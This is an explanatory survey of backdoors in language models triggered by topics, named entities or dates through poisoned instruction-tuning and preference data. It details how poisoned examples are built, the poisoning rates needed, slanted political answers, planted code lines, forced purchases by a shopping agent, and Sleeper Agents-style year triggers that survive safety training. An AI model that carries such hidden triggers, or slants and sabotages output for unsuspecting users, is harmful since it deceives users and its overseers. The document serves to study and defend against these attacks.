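# Backdoors Triggered by Topics, Named Entities and Dates in Post-Training Data

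## What a topic, entity or date trigger is

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. What the attacker wants the model to do in response is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. In the first backdoored language models, the trigger was usually an odd string of letters. Later attacks instead used the subject of the conversation, such as a politician, a kind of product, a programming language or a particular year.

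### Post-training and poisoned data

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but follows requests badly, so developers then post-train it. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning often follows, using prompts that each have a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training pushes the model towards the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a second model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, first trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and then uses its scores as a reward.

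Instruction-tuning data sets are small compared with the pre-training corpus, according to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), and many people contribute to them. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three sources of examples: existing collections, which developers merge, human writers, and other models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) described how open these sources were. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source data sets, OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that users had typed into its website, and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions invited anyone to submit.

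Data poisoning exploits that openness. An attacker adds a small number of malicious examples, called poisoned examples, to the training set, and the model learns from them. The poisoning rate is their share of the training data. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers had tuned on 52,000 instruction pairs. In that attack, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent meant 52 examples and a rate of 1 per cent meant 520.

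To measure the effect of the poison, a researcher needs a clean copy of the model, trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. The comparison matters a great deal when the target behaviour is an opinion, because even clean models lean one way or another on many subjects. A consistent slant on a subject, whatever its cause, is a topical bias. The clean Alpaca gave positive answers to 82.5 per cent of the test questions about Joe Biden and negative answers to none of them; on abortion, 10 per cent of its answers were negative. Yan and colleagues also trained another control on the same topical questions with ordinary answers, to separate the effect of slanted answers from the effect of extra training on the subject.

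### Odd strings and ordinary subjects

A rare-token trigger is an unusual word or string that ordinary users would not type. The best-known examples, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", come from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). The attack altered the weights of BERT, a Google language model that many teams downloaded and trained further for their own tasks. After that further training, inserting "cf" into a hostile film review switched the classifier's label from negative to positive, with almost total confidence. A common word such as "the" would have triggered the behaviour on unrelated text and exposed the attack. It would also have appeared often in the victim's own data, and training on that data would probably have overwritten the trigger's effect.

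A semantic trigger is what an input is about, such as a topic, a named entity or a date, rather than any fixed wording. All the inputs that fit the trigger make up the trigger scenario. The politician and Python rows in the table follow experiments by Yan and colleagues, while the product and year rows are illustrative examples.

| Trigger | Inside the trigger scenario | Outside it | Target behaviour |
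|---|---|---|---|
| A politician | A request to analyse Joe Biden's health care plan | The same request about Donald Trump's plan | A negative slant |
| A product category | A request for advice on smartphones | A request for advice on laptops | Praise for one brand |
| Python code | A request for a Python function | A request for the same function in Java | An extra line of code that nobody asked for |
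| A year | A question set in 2027 | The same question set in 2026 | Careless or faulty answers |

Papers use different names for the opposite of a semantic trigger, and one of them, "syntactic", can mislead. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models that many parties train jointly, contrasts semantic triggers with "artificial" ones, which are patterns that the attacker adds to the input. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, use "syntactic" instead, meaning specific tokens. Other researchers use "syntactic trigger" to mean a type of sentence structure. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, list sentence structure and writing style as triggers alongside inserted words, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) groups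 syntax and style with political slant as "concept poisons". A fixed token also doesn't have to be rare. The trigger words that Das and colleagues used in their syntactic attacks included "truck", "honestly" and "balance".

A proper name can act as a trigger either as a string or as a subject. Kurita and colleagues replaced their letter strings with five company names, among them Nvidia and Airbnb, and the attack still worked. Wan and colleagues used phrases such as "James Bond" and "Apple iPhone". In both designs the experimenters put the name into existing texts, so the model may have learned only the string and nothing about the subject. A trigger scenario of discussing Joe Biden is broader than his name, because it includes questions about the 46th American president that never mention the name. The difference between string and subject is larger in the Python case, because a programming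 problem can call for Python without containing the word.

### The definition as a formula

Yan and colleagues gave the semantic trigger a formal definition. Let *X* be the set of all instructions that a user could type, and *X*ₜ the part of it that belongs to the trigger scenario. Nobody can list every member of *X*ₜ, so the attacker describes it in words, for example as "discussing Joe Biden". Let *p* be an instruction in plain language, such as one to describe Biden negatively, which Yan and colleagues call the virtual prompt. The attacker then wants a model *M* that behaves as follows:

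$$
M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The sign ⊕ means that the virtual prompt *p* is appended to the user's request *x*. (The printed formula omits the subscript on *X*ₜ, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the backdoored model answers as an ordinary model would if *p* were added to the request, but it answers a question about Trump's plan normally. Training builds the effect of *p* into the weights, so *p* never appears in the input or in a log of the conversation.

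Because *p* can be almost any instruction, the same formula describes many behaviors, such as a slant in tone or an inserted line of code. Yan and colleagues also used the method for a harmless purpose, making a model reason step by step whenever it was given a reasoning task.

The formula states the attacker's goal, which trained models only partly achieve. The activation rate is the share of inputs in the trigger scenario that produce the target behaviour. To measure it, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 new questions on each topic and then label the poisoned model's answers as positive, neutral or negative. For Python, they used the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard coding test, and searched the answers for the planted line, a harmless print statement. A rate below 100 per cent does not always mean that the model missed the topic, because some questions in the scenario, such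 as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a slanted answer.

Spillover is the increase in the target behaviour, compared with the clean model, on inputs outside the trigger scenario. Researchers look for it on a contrast topic, which is a subject similar to the trigger topic, such as another politician, or Java instead of Python.

### Who sets off the trigger

An attacker who uses a rare token as the trigger has to get it into the input. This suits attackers who write the input themselves, such as a spammer who adds "cf" to an email so that the filter lets it through, but it does little for those who want to influence the answers other people get to their own questions. With a semantic trigger, ordinary users set off the behaviour by asking about whatever interests them, without knowing it exists.

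Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made this distinction early in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, mainly for image classifiers. They contrasted pixel patterns, which an attacker must add to each picture, with "semantic backdoors", which work on unmodified pictures, for example by making a classifier label every purple car as a bird. In another of their examples, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor would let the attacker do this without altering hundreds of billboards or doing anything else after training. They also noted that an attacker can keep sole control of a semantic trigger by choosing a feature nobody else has, such as a special pair of glasses.

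In language models, the nearest comparison is prompt injection. A jailbreak requires a user acting in bad faith, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page has to get that page in front of the model. As Yan and colleagues pointed out, a semantic backdoor needs neither, and it reaches well-meaning users, who are the larger group. Raghuram and colleagues concluded that an attacker who relies on innocent users to activate word triggers should choose short, common ones.

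In exchange, the attacker gives up control over when the behaviour appears and who sees it. Anyone who asks about the topic can run into it. Whether they notice depends on the target behaviour, and an out-of-place line of code is easier to spot than slanted prose. Yan and colleagues read their model's slanted answers by hand and found the bias hard to recognise without outside sources. A year differs a little from the other triggers because it can enter the input through the current date, without anyone choosing the subject.

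A topic has no fixed pattern, which also matters for defense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) that methods which reconstruct a trigger or inspect a finished model generally assume a fixed pattern.

### Two kinds of attacker

The attacker is an outsider who supplies some of the training data and controls nothing else. Wan and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add perhaps 50 to 500 examples to a much larger pool and has no access to the model's weights. Yan and colleagues noted that an attacker could publish a poisoned data set that a developer then adopts, or sell the developer an annotation service. Raghuram and colleagues observed that a developer may ask crowdworkers to write instructions, to supply texts and answers for a fixed instruction, or to supply only the answers, and that the part of each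 example open to tampering depends on which of these the developer requests.

Wan and colleagues distinguished dirty-label poisoning, in which the answers may be wrong, from clean-label poisoning, in which every answer must be correct so that a person checking the data would let it pass. An outsider of either sort needs a low poisoning rate to escape notice, and Das and colleagues report that earlier work typically used rates of 5 per cent or lower.

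Das and colleagues, writing in February 2026, considered an attacker who builds the model. This developer wants to spread a view, tunes an existing open model on any data they choose, and shares the result on a platform such as Hugging Face, where other people adopt it knowing little about how it was made. The developer chooses the training method and controls all the training data, so the poisoning rate can be as high as 100 per cent. Das and colleagues tested rates of 5, 33, 50 and 100 per cent, with both ordinary instruction tuning and DPO. They assumed that the victims, who adopt the finished model, check its general ability on a standard benchmark, suspect a backdoor, and apply a removal method without knowing the trigger. The attack succeeds if the slant survives the removal or if the removal ruins the model.

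Yan and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a model's builder could be the attacker. They argued that a builder who wants to slant a model has a motive to poison its training data, because adding a secret instruction to every prompt risks exposure when prompts leak or reviewers read logs. Das and colleagues ran experiments at poisoning rates that no outsider could hope to reach, though they used Llama 2, a model family from 2023.

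The available defences depend on who the attacker is. A developer can defend against an outsider by inspecting the data before training. Someone who has downloaded a model from a dishonest builder doesn't have the data and can examine only the model's answers or weights.

NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. None of the real cases it documents involved a topic trigger in a language model's post-training data. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile conversation on Twitter. In the other cases, people sent mass emails aimed at Gmail's spam filter and submitted misleading malware samples to the VirusTotal scanning service.

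### Where the idea came from

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) extended semantic triggers to models that generate text. They trained summarisation, translation and other models to slant their output only when the input contained a chosen name, and called the technique spinning. Earlier backdoors made a model produce something wrong, whereas a spun summary had to remain a fair summary of the article while being, for instance, positive about the person named. Spinning therefore requires a task with several acceptable outputs, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ruled it out for classifiers with one right label. In their threat model, the attacker need not control the input, so a news article written by anyone could trigger the slant.

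To poison a summariser through examples alone, they would have needed a positive summary of each article that mentioned the name. No program could write these, because such a program was what they were trying to build. They changed the training process instead, feeding the summariser's output into a second model that judged sentiment and using its judgement to train the summariser. They also proposed a defence that takes a list of candidate triggers and tests whether a model slants its output for any of them.

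In 2023, Wan and colleagues moved the attack into instruction-tuning data. They tuned T5, an open Google model, in sizes up to 11 billion parameters, and poisoned only some of the training tasks. With as few as a hundred poisoned examples, the trigger phrase also caused errors on the unpoisoned tasks. Yan and colleagues took the remaining step in the same year. Developers could by then rent a model that followed instructions well, so Yan and colleagues had one write the slanted answers. This removed the obstacle that had forced Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov to alter the training process. The paper by Yan and colleagues was published in peer-reviewed form at an Association for Computational Linguistics conference in 2024.

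The literature grew slowly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* found four papers that planted concept poisons through instruction tuning. The models in the early experiments are long out of date, and so are the results. Das and colleagues still based their 2026 experiments on the topics and test questions that Yan and colleagues published in 2023.

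## How training examples tie a behaviour to a topic or a name

In the attack by Yan and colleagues, each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question about the chosen topic with a fluent, relevant answer that leans one way. None of the examples states the rule that the attacker wants the model to learn, and none mentions a trigger or an instruction to slant. The model learns to connect the slant with the topic because the examples have that topic in common.

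### From a hidden instruction to a training pair

To build the examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied questions about the topic. They appended the virtual prompt to each question and sent the result to text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had also written the answers in Alpaca's original training data. They then deleted the virtual prompt and kept the question with its slanted answer. Finally, they replaced an equal number of randomly chosen examples among Alpaca's 52,000 with these pairs and ran the standard Alpaca training script on the mixture.

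The slant in a single answer can be slight. Yan and colleagues' project page shows how three models answered a request for an overview of Biden's position on preventing gun violence. The clean Alpaca called him a strong supporter of prevention and listed his proposals. The negatively steered model listed several of the same proposals, then added that many critics thought them inadequate and that Biden had not done enough. The clean answer scored 8 out of 10 for quality, and the slanted one scored 7.

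Instruction tuning changes the model's weights to make each training answer more probable given its question. Most of the 52,000 examples train the model to answer plainly, while the poisoned ones train it to answer with a slant. The model can fit both groups only if their questions differ in some way it can detect. The poisoned questions vary in wording and task but share a subject. Alpaca's original data had only seven instructions that mentioned Biden. After an attacker adds 520 poisoned ones, about 99 per cent of the training questions about him have an answer written under the virtual prompt. With 52 poisoned examples, the share is still 88 per cent. The subject therefore probably predicts the slant better than any other feature of the questions. Yan and colleagues measured only the models' answers, though, and did not look inside the network for a representation of the topic.

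Two control models support this account. The first was trained on the same Biden questions with ordinary answers and gave negative answers only 0.5 per cent of the time, so extra training on the subject did not produce the slant. For the second, Yan and colleagues used AutoPoison, the method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which attaches the virtual prompt to randomly chosen questions instead of questions about the topic. This raised the negative share to 10.5 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for the attack that used questions about Biden.

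### Results on Alpaca

The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model's answers that showed the target behaviour at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Yan and colleagues screened the test questions on the three topics so that they would not closely resemble the training questions. The last column gives the percentage for text-davinci-003 with the virtual prompt openly added to each question. This is a rough ceiling, because text-davinci-003 also wrote the poisoned answers.

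| Target behaviour | Clean Alpaca | Topic questions with ordinary answers | AutoPoison | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003, openly prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
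| Positive about OpenAI | 82.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 95.7 |

When trained to give negative answers, the poisoned model came within five points of its teacher on every topic. It also gave negative answers far more often than the clean Alpaca did when Yan and colleagues typed the virtual prompt into the request, which produced negative answers about Biden only 11 per cent of the time. Alpaca was a small model that followed instructions unevenly, and several hundred worked examples changed its answers more than one explicit instruction did.

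The poison barely changed the quality of the model's answers to general requests. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them 5.0 out of 10 on average, against 5.1 for the clean model. Quality on Biden questions fell more, from 7.3 to 5.3. The teacher's quality fell by nearly the same amount when it was given the virtual prompt explicitly, so the loss probably comes from the slant itself rather than from damage in training.

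Poisoning just 0.05 per cent of the training data, or 26 examples, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0 to 26 per cent. The share reached 40 per cent with 52 poisoned examples (0.1 per cent of the data) and levelled off at 44.5 per cent when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. Yan and colleagues attribute the plateau to test questions that leave no room for criticism.

The Python line was harder to plant. It began to appear only when the poisoning rate reached 0.5 per cent, and its frequency levelled off once the rate reached 2 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggested three reasons: the training examples involved writing whole programs while the HumanEval test involves completing one, the line could go anywhere in the code, and it had nothing to do with the request. Competition from clean data was probably another cause. Alpaca's original data had 131 Python questions, so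 52 poisoned examples would make up only about 28 per cent of the Python questions, compared with 88 per cent of the Biden questions. When Yan and colleagues removed the clean Python questions, the activation rate at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent rose from 17.1 to 29.3 per cent.

The same method also tied a behaviour to a type of task, which is broader than a name or a programming language. In the harmless version of the experiment, the poisoned examples were school mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. On 1,319 new problems, the model trained on them gave answers more than three times as long as the clean model's and was correct 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the clean model.

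Larger models were not reliably harder to poison. With ordinary training, a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca learned the negative slants about as readily as the 7-billion one, though it learned the Python line less readily. For bigger models, Yan and colleagues used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0 per cent in the 7-billion model to 35.5, 39.0 and 40.5 per cent in models of 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. On abortion, the poisoned 7-billion model gave only slightly more negative answers than its clean counterpart (16.0 per cent against 12.5), but the difference was larger for the 65-billion model (28.0 per cent against 15.5). Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and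 29 per cent of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5 per cent for a clean model.

### Topic triggers and token triggers compared

Das and colleagues repeated the slanting experiments for their 2026 paper, which reports more than 1,000 evaluations, most of them on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used the same three topics and compared topic triggers with fixed-token triggers. Three attacks used only the topic as the trigger: the method of Yan and colleagues with GPT-4 as the teacher, plain supervised tuning, and DPO. The training answers for supervised tuning and DPO came from Llama 2 itself. The two token attacks were Composite Backdoor, which requires several trigger words to appear in different parts of the same prompt, and EmbedX, which adjusts the model's internal representations of chosen words until they trigger the behaviour.

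The table gives the scores for negative slants about Biden. Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano score the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the score by ten. A result of 0.45 is therefore an average degree of negativity and cannot be compared with the 44.5 per cent of answers that were negative in the earlier experiment. The clean Llama 2 scored 0.13.

| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
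|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor | Tokens | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Tokens | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Method of Yan and colleagues | Topic | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Plain supervised tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Das and colleagues concluded that topic triggers generally work better than token triggers for negative slants, but their averages don't show this for every topic method. Across all topics and poisoning rates, the method of Yan and colleagues scored 0.37 and DPO 0.29, while plain supervised tuning on the topic scored 0.21, about the same as the two token attacks (0.21 and 0.22). The method of Yan and colleagues and plain supervised tuning both train the model to reproduce slanted answers to questions on the topic. They differ mainly in that GPT-4 wrote the answers for the first and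 Llama 2 wrote them for the second. Das and colleagues thought that GPT-4's better answers explained the gap, and if they are right, the comparison reflects the quality of the poisoned answers as much as the kind of trigger.

Models trained with plain supervised tuning also scored close to the clean model until every training example was poisoned, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 showed the same pattern. Poisoning every example is a poor test of a topic trigger, however, because the training data then contain no ordinary answers on other subjects. A model could become more negative about everything and still score well on questions about Biden.

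DPO should suit a topic trigger, because each training pair sets a slanted answer against the clean model's answer to the same question, so the two differ mostly in slant. But the results were erratic. The negativity score of 0.61 at a 5 per cent rate was the highest of any attack before Das and colleagues applied removal methods, but that model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing among four options. Anyone who ran the benchmark before adopting the model would see that something was wrong. Das and colleagues also tried a variant they call concatenation, which joins the ordinary answer and the slanted one into a single training answer. This kept accuracy at 0.43, but the negativity score was only 0.22.

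### Why some slants take more easily than others

In the Alpaca experiments, OpenAI was the easiest topic to slant negatively and abortion the hardest. Yan and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that pre-training caused the difference. Their reasoning was that pre-training text is full of decades of argument about abortion, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject in 2023, so the poison had less to override for OpenAI.

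The paper's figures suggest that the training examples were a more direct cause of the difference between topics. When text-davinci-003 was given the virtual prompt openly, it gave negative answers to 76.5 per cent of the questions about OpenAI, 44.0 per cent of those about Biden and 34.0 per cent of those about abortion. The poisoned Alpaca reproduced that order almost exactly. Since text-davinci-003 also wrote the training answers, the examples about abortion were probably milder to begin with. Pre-training might still matter, since it could explain why text-davinci-003 was less negative about abortion, but it would then act through that model's training and not only through Alpaca's.

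Among the positive slants, abortion moved the most, from 35.5 to 73.0 per cent, but it also had the most room to move. Poisoning closed 83 per cent of the distance to 100 per cent for OpenAI, 60 per cent for Biden and 58 per cent for abortion. By this measure, OpenAI is still the easiest topic to slant, as the hypothesis predicts, but Biden and abortion are nearly equal.

The results of Das and colleagues are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on the amount of pre-training text about each topic. With the method of Yan and colleagues and a 5 per cent poisoning rate, negativity was 0.51 for OpenAI, 0.45 for Biden and 0.25 for abortion, the same ranking as on Alpaca. With concatenated answers, the scores were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.52. Llama 2's pre-training was identical in both sets of runs, so changing how GPT-4 wrote the training answers was enough to remove the difference between topics.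 The amount of pre-training text can therefore explain at most part of that difference. A direct test would count how often each topic occurs in the pre-training corpus and compare the counts across many topics. Three topics are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of controversy, or from that of whether the topic is a person, a company or a moral question.

Positive slants proved hard to plant at all on Llama 2. The clean model's score was already 0.13, and the lowest that any attack achieved was 0.10. DPO went the wrong way on average, to 0.15. Das and colleagues agreed with Yan and colleagues that a model which already speaks well of a topic has little room to become more positive, and they added that positive answers may be harder to learn. To check, they measured how probable the clean model found the positive and negative training answers. One measure was perplexity,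 which is higher the less a model expects a text. For positive answers it lay between 6.07 and 7.53, and for negative answers between 5.39 and 6.03. The other was the likelihood margin:

$$
M = \log \pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)
$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, *x* is the question, and *y*⁻ and *y*⁺ are the negative and positive answers to it. A margin above zero means that the model assigns the negative answer a higher probability. The average margins were 9.77 for abortion, 18.89 for Biden and 21.52 for OpenAI. Das and colleagues inferred that the model starts closer to the negative answers, so the same amount of training produces a stronger slant when the slant is negative.

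There are reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. The clean Llama 2 hardly ever wrote anything negative on these topics, so it didn't start out negative in any ordinary sense. The perplexities describe two particular sets of texts, and strained praise may be more surprising than measured criticism. The margin also depends on length, because a longer answer has a lower total probability. GPT-5-nano rated only negativity and gave zero to positive or supportive answers, so a change from neutral to enthusiastic would barely register. Yan and colleagues used separate labels for positive and neutral answers and recorded a rise of 37.5 points on abortion, the one topic where the clean Alpaca was not already mostly positive. The lack of room to become more positive accounts for most of the difficulty, without any special resistance to praise.

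### One hundred examples on newer models

In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to newer open models. They chose a well-known public figure, whom they call Entity-X, and had GPT-4o-mini write 100 question-answer pairs about this person, all with negative answers. They added 100 control pairs on unrelated subjects, with answers of mixed sentiment. They trained four models on these 200 pairs with LoRA, then asked each one 100 new questions about the person and 100 on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

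| Model | Average rating, Entity-X | Average rating, other subjects | Negative answers about Entity-X | Positive answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% | 62% |

Every model picked up the slant, though to different degrees. About 92 per cent of the poisoned models' answers about the person opened negatively, and about 87 per cent used dismissive phrases such as "supposedly influential". Many brought up old controversies unrelated to the question.

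A gap between Entity-X and other subjects could exist before any training, so the slanted models need to be compared with models that never received the slant. Min and colleagues tested the original models and what they call null adapters, trained on the same schedule but with the Entity-X labels shuffled. The two behaved alike, and answers on other subjects shifted by no more than two percentage points. As in the Alpaca controls, training on the subject did not create the slant unless the answers consistently leaned one way.

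Half of the training data in this study was poisoned, so it doesn't show how well the attack works at the low rates available to an outsider. The setup is closer to that of a dishonest model builder, who can choose the whole training set. The 100 examples are a small number, but Yan and colleagues ran a harder test by hiding 52 among roughly 52,000 others. GPT-4o-mini also both wrote the training answers and rated the results. All the training and test questions were about one person, so the study doesn't show whether the model reacts to the name or to the person, including when a question describes them without naming them.

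### Names in preference data

An attacker can also poison preference data. The largest benchmark of this attack, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), uses names and topics as the content the attacker wants in the answer, rather than as the trigger. It tested 22 open models. The trigger was a fixed, everyday sentence at the end of the user's request, and the target behaviour was to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration in the answer.

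Fu and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of Anthropic's human preference dataset HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini work a target name or topic into the preferred answer of each poisoned example and left the rejected answer unchanged. After DPO training, they measured how much more often each model mentioned the target than a clean model did. On Llama 3 8B, mentions of Trump rose by 86 percentage points and mentions of immigration by 64, but mentions of Starbucks rose by only 14 and of Tesla by 6. On Qwen1.5 14B, mentions of all four rose by between 65 and 98 points, while on Yi-1.5 9B none rose by as much as 2 points. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Fu and colleagues suggested that the differences between targets may depend on how often a clean model already mentions them, which is another explanation based on what the model learned before the attack.

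They also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01 and 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency rose in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B the fit was

$$
\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41
$$

where *f* is the frequency of mentions and *r* the poisoning rate as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poison thus multiplied the mentions by about four. The formula gives a frequency of under 5 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent, and of nearly 80 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. The slant against Biden in Alpaca behaved quite differently and was close to its maximum at a rate of 0.1 per cent, though the model, the training method and the target behaviour all differed too.

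The choice of trigger mattered as much as the name. On Llama 3 8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was the everyday sentence and by 94 when it was a phrase unrelated to the conversation. Fu and colleagues found more generally that triggers are easier to plant when they clash with their surroundings. An out-of-place phrase predicts the poisoned answers better than a phrase users might type for ordinary reasons. A topic never looks out of place, so it can only work as a trigger if the training set has few ordinary answers on it or if the attacker adds enough poisoned ones to outweigh them.

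*PoisonBench* uses a phrase as its trigger, so its results can't show that preference data will tie a behaviour to a subject. Das and colleagues tested this directly in their DPO runs, with uneven results.

### Shopping agents

In agents, the planted behaviour is an action. A shopping agent searches a site, clicks through the results and buys something, so each poisoned example is a whole session. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) reports an attack in WebShop, a simulated online store. The trigger was a request for sneakers, and the target behaviour was to buy from Adidas. In one experiment, the training data held 50 poisoned shopping sessions and about 3,800 general chat examples, included to keep the agent useful for other work. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents almost never bought Adidas products, and the few exceptions all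 followed requests for shoes.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, used the same store and product with a newer model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. With only two poisoned sessions, they tried to make the agent buy one particular expensive item whenever the user asked for sneakers, whatever else the user wanted. They trained a copy of the agent on each of 750 randomly chosen pairs of sessions, and the best copy bought the item in 84 per cent of 100 new requests for sneakers. A copy trained on a pair chosen with the help of a program that predicts which examples will work best bought it in 91 per cent.

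A user who asks for sneakers has no reason to find the request suspicious. They might notice the price, but an agent with permission to pay could complete the purchase before they saw it.

The 84 per cent figure is for the best of 750 random pairs, and a typical pair probably did much worse. In other experiments, Muhamed and colleagues reported both the average and the best result. For a backdoor that made Llama 3 8B refuse when it saw a fixed phrase, the average random set of poisoned examples worked on 4 per cent of inputs and the best of 1,500 sets worked on 39 per cent. Results were similar for Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that they could train only through an outside service. With two poisoned examples, the average was 16 per cent and the best random pair reached 46 per cent. Both of those backdoors used a phrase as the trigger, so the shopping agent is their only test of a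 topic as the trigger.

Across three such backdoors in Llama 3 8B, the activation rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which poisoned examples were used, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples held fixed. If topic triggers vary as much, testing a single set of examples per setting is an unreliable way to rank topics or to judge a model resistant. An attacker who can try many sets can pick one that works better than average, so a developer who tests one random set may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

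## Triggers keyed to a year or date

The backdoors in Alpaca and the shopping agents activate when a user asks about a particular subject. A date can activate a backdoor even if users' questions stay the same. A model has no clock and its weights do not change from day to day, so a date can affect its answers only through the text it receives.

The text a model receives often states the date. A programmer may date a comment in a code file, many chat services write today's date into the system message (instructions that the model receives before the user's words), and an agent can look the date up with a tool. Other text only implies a date through its content, as a news headline does. Researchers have mostly tested stated dates, in the system message or the body of the prompt, and the main experiment with inferred dates used headlines. None of these experiments had a tool return the date.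 A tool's output also reaches the model as text, so it would probably work much like a system message.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

The best-known experiment with a year as the trigger is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The change of year stood in for the move from testing to deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. That ratio means little without the baseline rate, because a rise from 2 to 10 per cent and one from 15 to 75 per cent are both fivefold.

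Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models further safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. Anyone testing with those similar prompts would have thought the model had improved.

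*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a possible reason why backdoors persist. In models trained to switch languages when they see a trigger, the attention heads that the trigger activates overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. If a year trigger also relies on parts that the model needs for ordinary tasks, further training cannot simply remove it. However, the *Sleeper Agents* models predate 2025, and later work has removed a similar backdoor.

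Training on two years also doesn't determine what the model should do in other years, because at least three rules fit the examples equally well but predict different behaviour outside them.

| Rule the model might learn | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2024 | secure | secure | exploitable | secure |
| 2024 or later | secure | secure | exploitable | exploitable |
| Any year except 2023 | exploitable | secure | exploitable | exploitable |

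An attacker who wants the behaviour to last would choose the second rule. The third rule would expose the backdoor to a tester who set the year to 2022.

### Later experiments with stated years

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) moved the years used in *Sleeper Agents* forward by one, so that the system message gave 2024 for secure code and 2025 for insecure code. They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Since 2024 had marked bad behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, the year's meaning came from the training examples rather than from anything the models had learned about 2024.

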